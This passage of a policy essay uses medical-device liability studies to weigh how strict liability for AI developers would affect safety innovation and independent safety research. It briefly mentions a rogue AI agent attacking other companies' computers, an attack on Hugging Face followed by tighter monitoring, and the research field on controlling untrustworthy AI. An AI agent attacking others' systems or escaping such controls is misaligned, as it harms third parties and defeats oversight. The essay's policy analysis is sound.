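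Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants, the products at the centre of the lawsuits. After 1990, patenting for the remaining implants fell by 36% relative to other devices. Implant patents by American firms also fell relative to those by foreign firms, which could more easily buy materials elsewhere. This makes falling patient demand a less likely explanation. Galasso and Luo estimate that the lost devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year, without subtracting any benefit from fewer injuries.

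In 1998 Congress exempted material suppliers that took no part in designing or making the implants. Patenting began to recover gradually four to five years later. Galasso and Luo say something similar could happen in AI and robotics, because large suppliers in those fields sell general-purpose inputs to many small firms that could go bankrupt.

Character Technologies, which filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in October 2026, is a partial parallel. Families had also sued Google, a much richer company, over its alleged part in building the product. A frontier developer that feared such claims might refuse to let small companies use its model for medicine or therapy. But an exemption like the one from 1998 would be harder to justify for AI, because the developer of a model can often reduce the harm that deployers' products do, whereas DuPont could not make a badly designed jaw implant safe by changing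 how it sold its polymer.

Actual lawsuits may affect invention differently from the fear of them. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) followed 45 leading medical-device companies from 1995 to 2020. While a company was defending major lawsuits over one type of device, it was about 40% less likely to apply to sell a new device of that type. The lawsuits lasted seven years on average, but the company's patenting did not slow. Its applications to sell new devices recovered soon after the lawsuits ended, and the devices it introduced during and after them were safer than its earlier ones.

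So litigation seems to have delayed new products more than it stopped research. Lawyers contributed to the delay, because they advise companies to be careful about redesigning a product during a lawsuit, when a claimant may use the new design as evidence that the old one was defective. This advice does not always delay changes, since OpenAI and Character Technologies added safeguards soon after families sued them.

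However, Viscusi's article cites a study by Paul Rubin and Joanna Shepherd that linked state laws limiting liability to 24,000 fewer accidental deaths between 1981 and 2000. Both findings could be right, because lower liability might reduce the number of new devices and still save lives, for instance by making existing medicines and safety equipment cheaper.

### How far the evidence applies to AI

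Nobody has done a comparable study of AI developers. The medical evidence is most relevant to deployers, who resemble the doctors in the malpractice study. A bank that has to pay for its agent's mistakes will want safer agents, which will give developers a reason to invent them. The medical evidence is less relevant to harm that strangers suffer when no customer is involved, because inventors in the malpractice study were responding to what buyers wanted.

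Demand can produce safety inventions even without a change in liability. In 2009 a Los Angeles hospital disclosed that it had given more than 200 patients up to eight times the normal dose of radiation in brain scans, and the *New York Times* then published over 20 articles about such accidents. VoxEU's *Risk-mitigating technologies* reports Galasso and Luo's finding that patenting of radiation-safety features afterwards rose by more than 100% relative to other features of the same machines, and launches of new machines rose by about 30% relative to other medical devices. Hospitals wanted safer scanners because their own patients were at risk. Companies whose computers a rogue AI agent might attack can't protect themselves in the same way by buying a safer product from the agent's developer.

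Patents are also an imperfect measure for AI. A device company can use a patent to stop rivals from copying its invention for years. AI safety methods often spread through published papers and staff who change jobs, so a developer keeps less of the benefit. Medical devices also already needed approval from a regulator, so these studies mostly show what liability adds to regulation. They provide little evidence about what liability would do alone, and none about losses large enough to bankrupt the whole industry.

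The timing of the effect may matter even more than its size. Trout and colleagues report that the length of task an AI agent can complete alone is doubling roughly every four months. If that continued for a year, agents could do tasks eight times as long. If a state made developers strictly liable in 2027, and invention responded as slowly as it did to the malpractice caps, most of the effect would come after 2032. The delay would probably be shorter for software, which is quicker to develop than a heart valve and doesn't need years of clinical trials. Weil adds that the expectation of liability changes behaviour, so a clear statute could start to work before the first verdict.

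### Whether independent safety research becomes redundant

If developers have to pay for the harm they cause, charities and governments probably shouldn't fund some kinds of safety work, because their grants would mostly replace money that developers would have spent anyway. For example, engineers already know how to isolate a test system from the internet, and a developer facing lawsuits has a strong reason to hire them. Developers will also keep refining methods that make their products more reliable.

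The argument is much weaker for precautions that do not exist yet. After the radiation accidents, manufacturers revived a technique that cut doses by 80% to 90% but made images slower to produce and less clear. Pressure got the technique into hospitals quickly because it had already been available for years. OpenAI's first changes after the attack on Hugging Face were also existing precautions: tighter internet access, more monitoring and pauses.

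There is less existing safety research to draw on for loss of control. Trout traces the science of controlling useful but untrustworthy AI systems to a paper by Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues, and the science of testing for dangerous capabilities to one by Megan Kinniment and colleagues. Both papers are only a few years old and came from non-profit groups, Redwood Research and the organisation now called METR. No court had required them. Independent researchers also have no reason to fear that a discovery will raise their own legal duties, as a developer might under negligence law.

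Legal pressure can make non-profits' safety research more valuable. Suppose a non-profit develops a safeguard that would prevent $20 million of harm a year at each of five developers. The research prevents $20 million of harm a year if only one developer adopts the safeguard voluntarily, but $100 million if courts, insurers or regulators get all five to adopt it.

Better measurement can have a similar effect. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a trusted outside test of the model's autonomy would have made the law easier to enforce, and it would also have been useful to an underwriter or a buyer. The developer has less reason to build such a test, because an unclear result leaves it more room to argue.

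Independent researchers often need developers to give them access to unreleased models and internal records, and a developer that expects to be sued may share less of both. A legislature could protect some of that access by requiring developers to admit outside evaluators, or by limiting how claimants can use the evaluators' findings. If those limits were too broad, victims would lose evidence they need to trace the harm to its cause.
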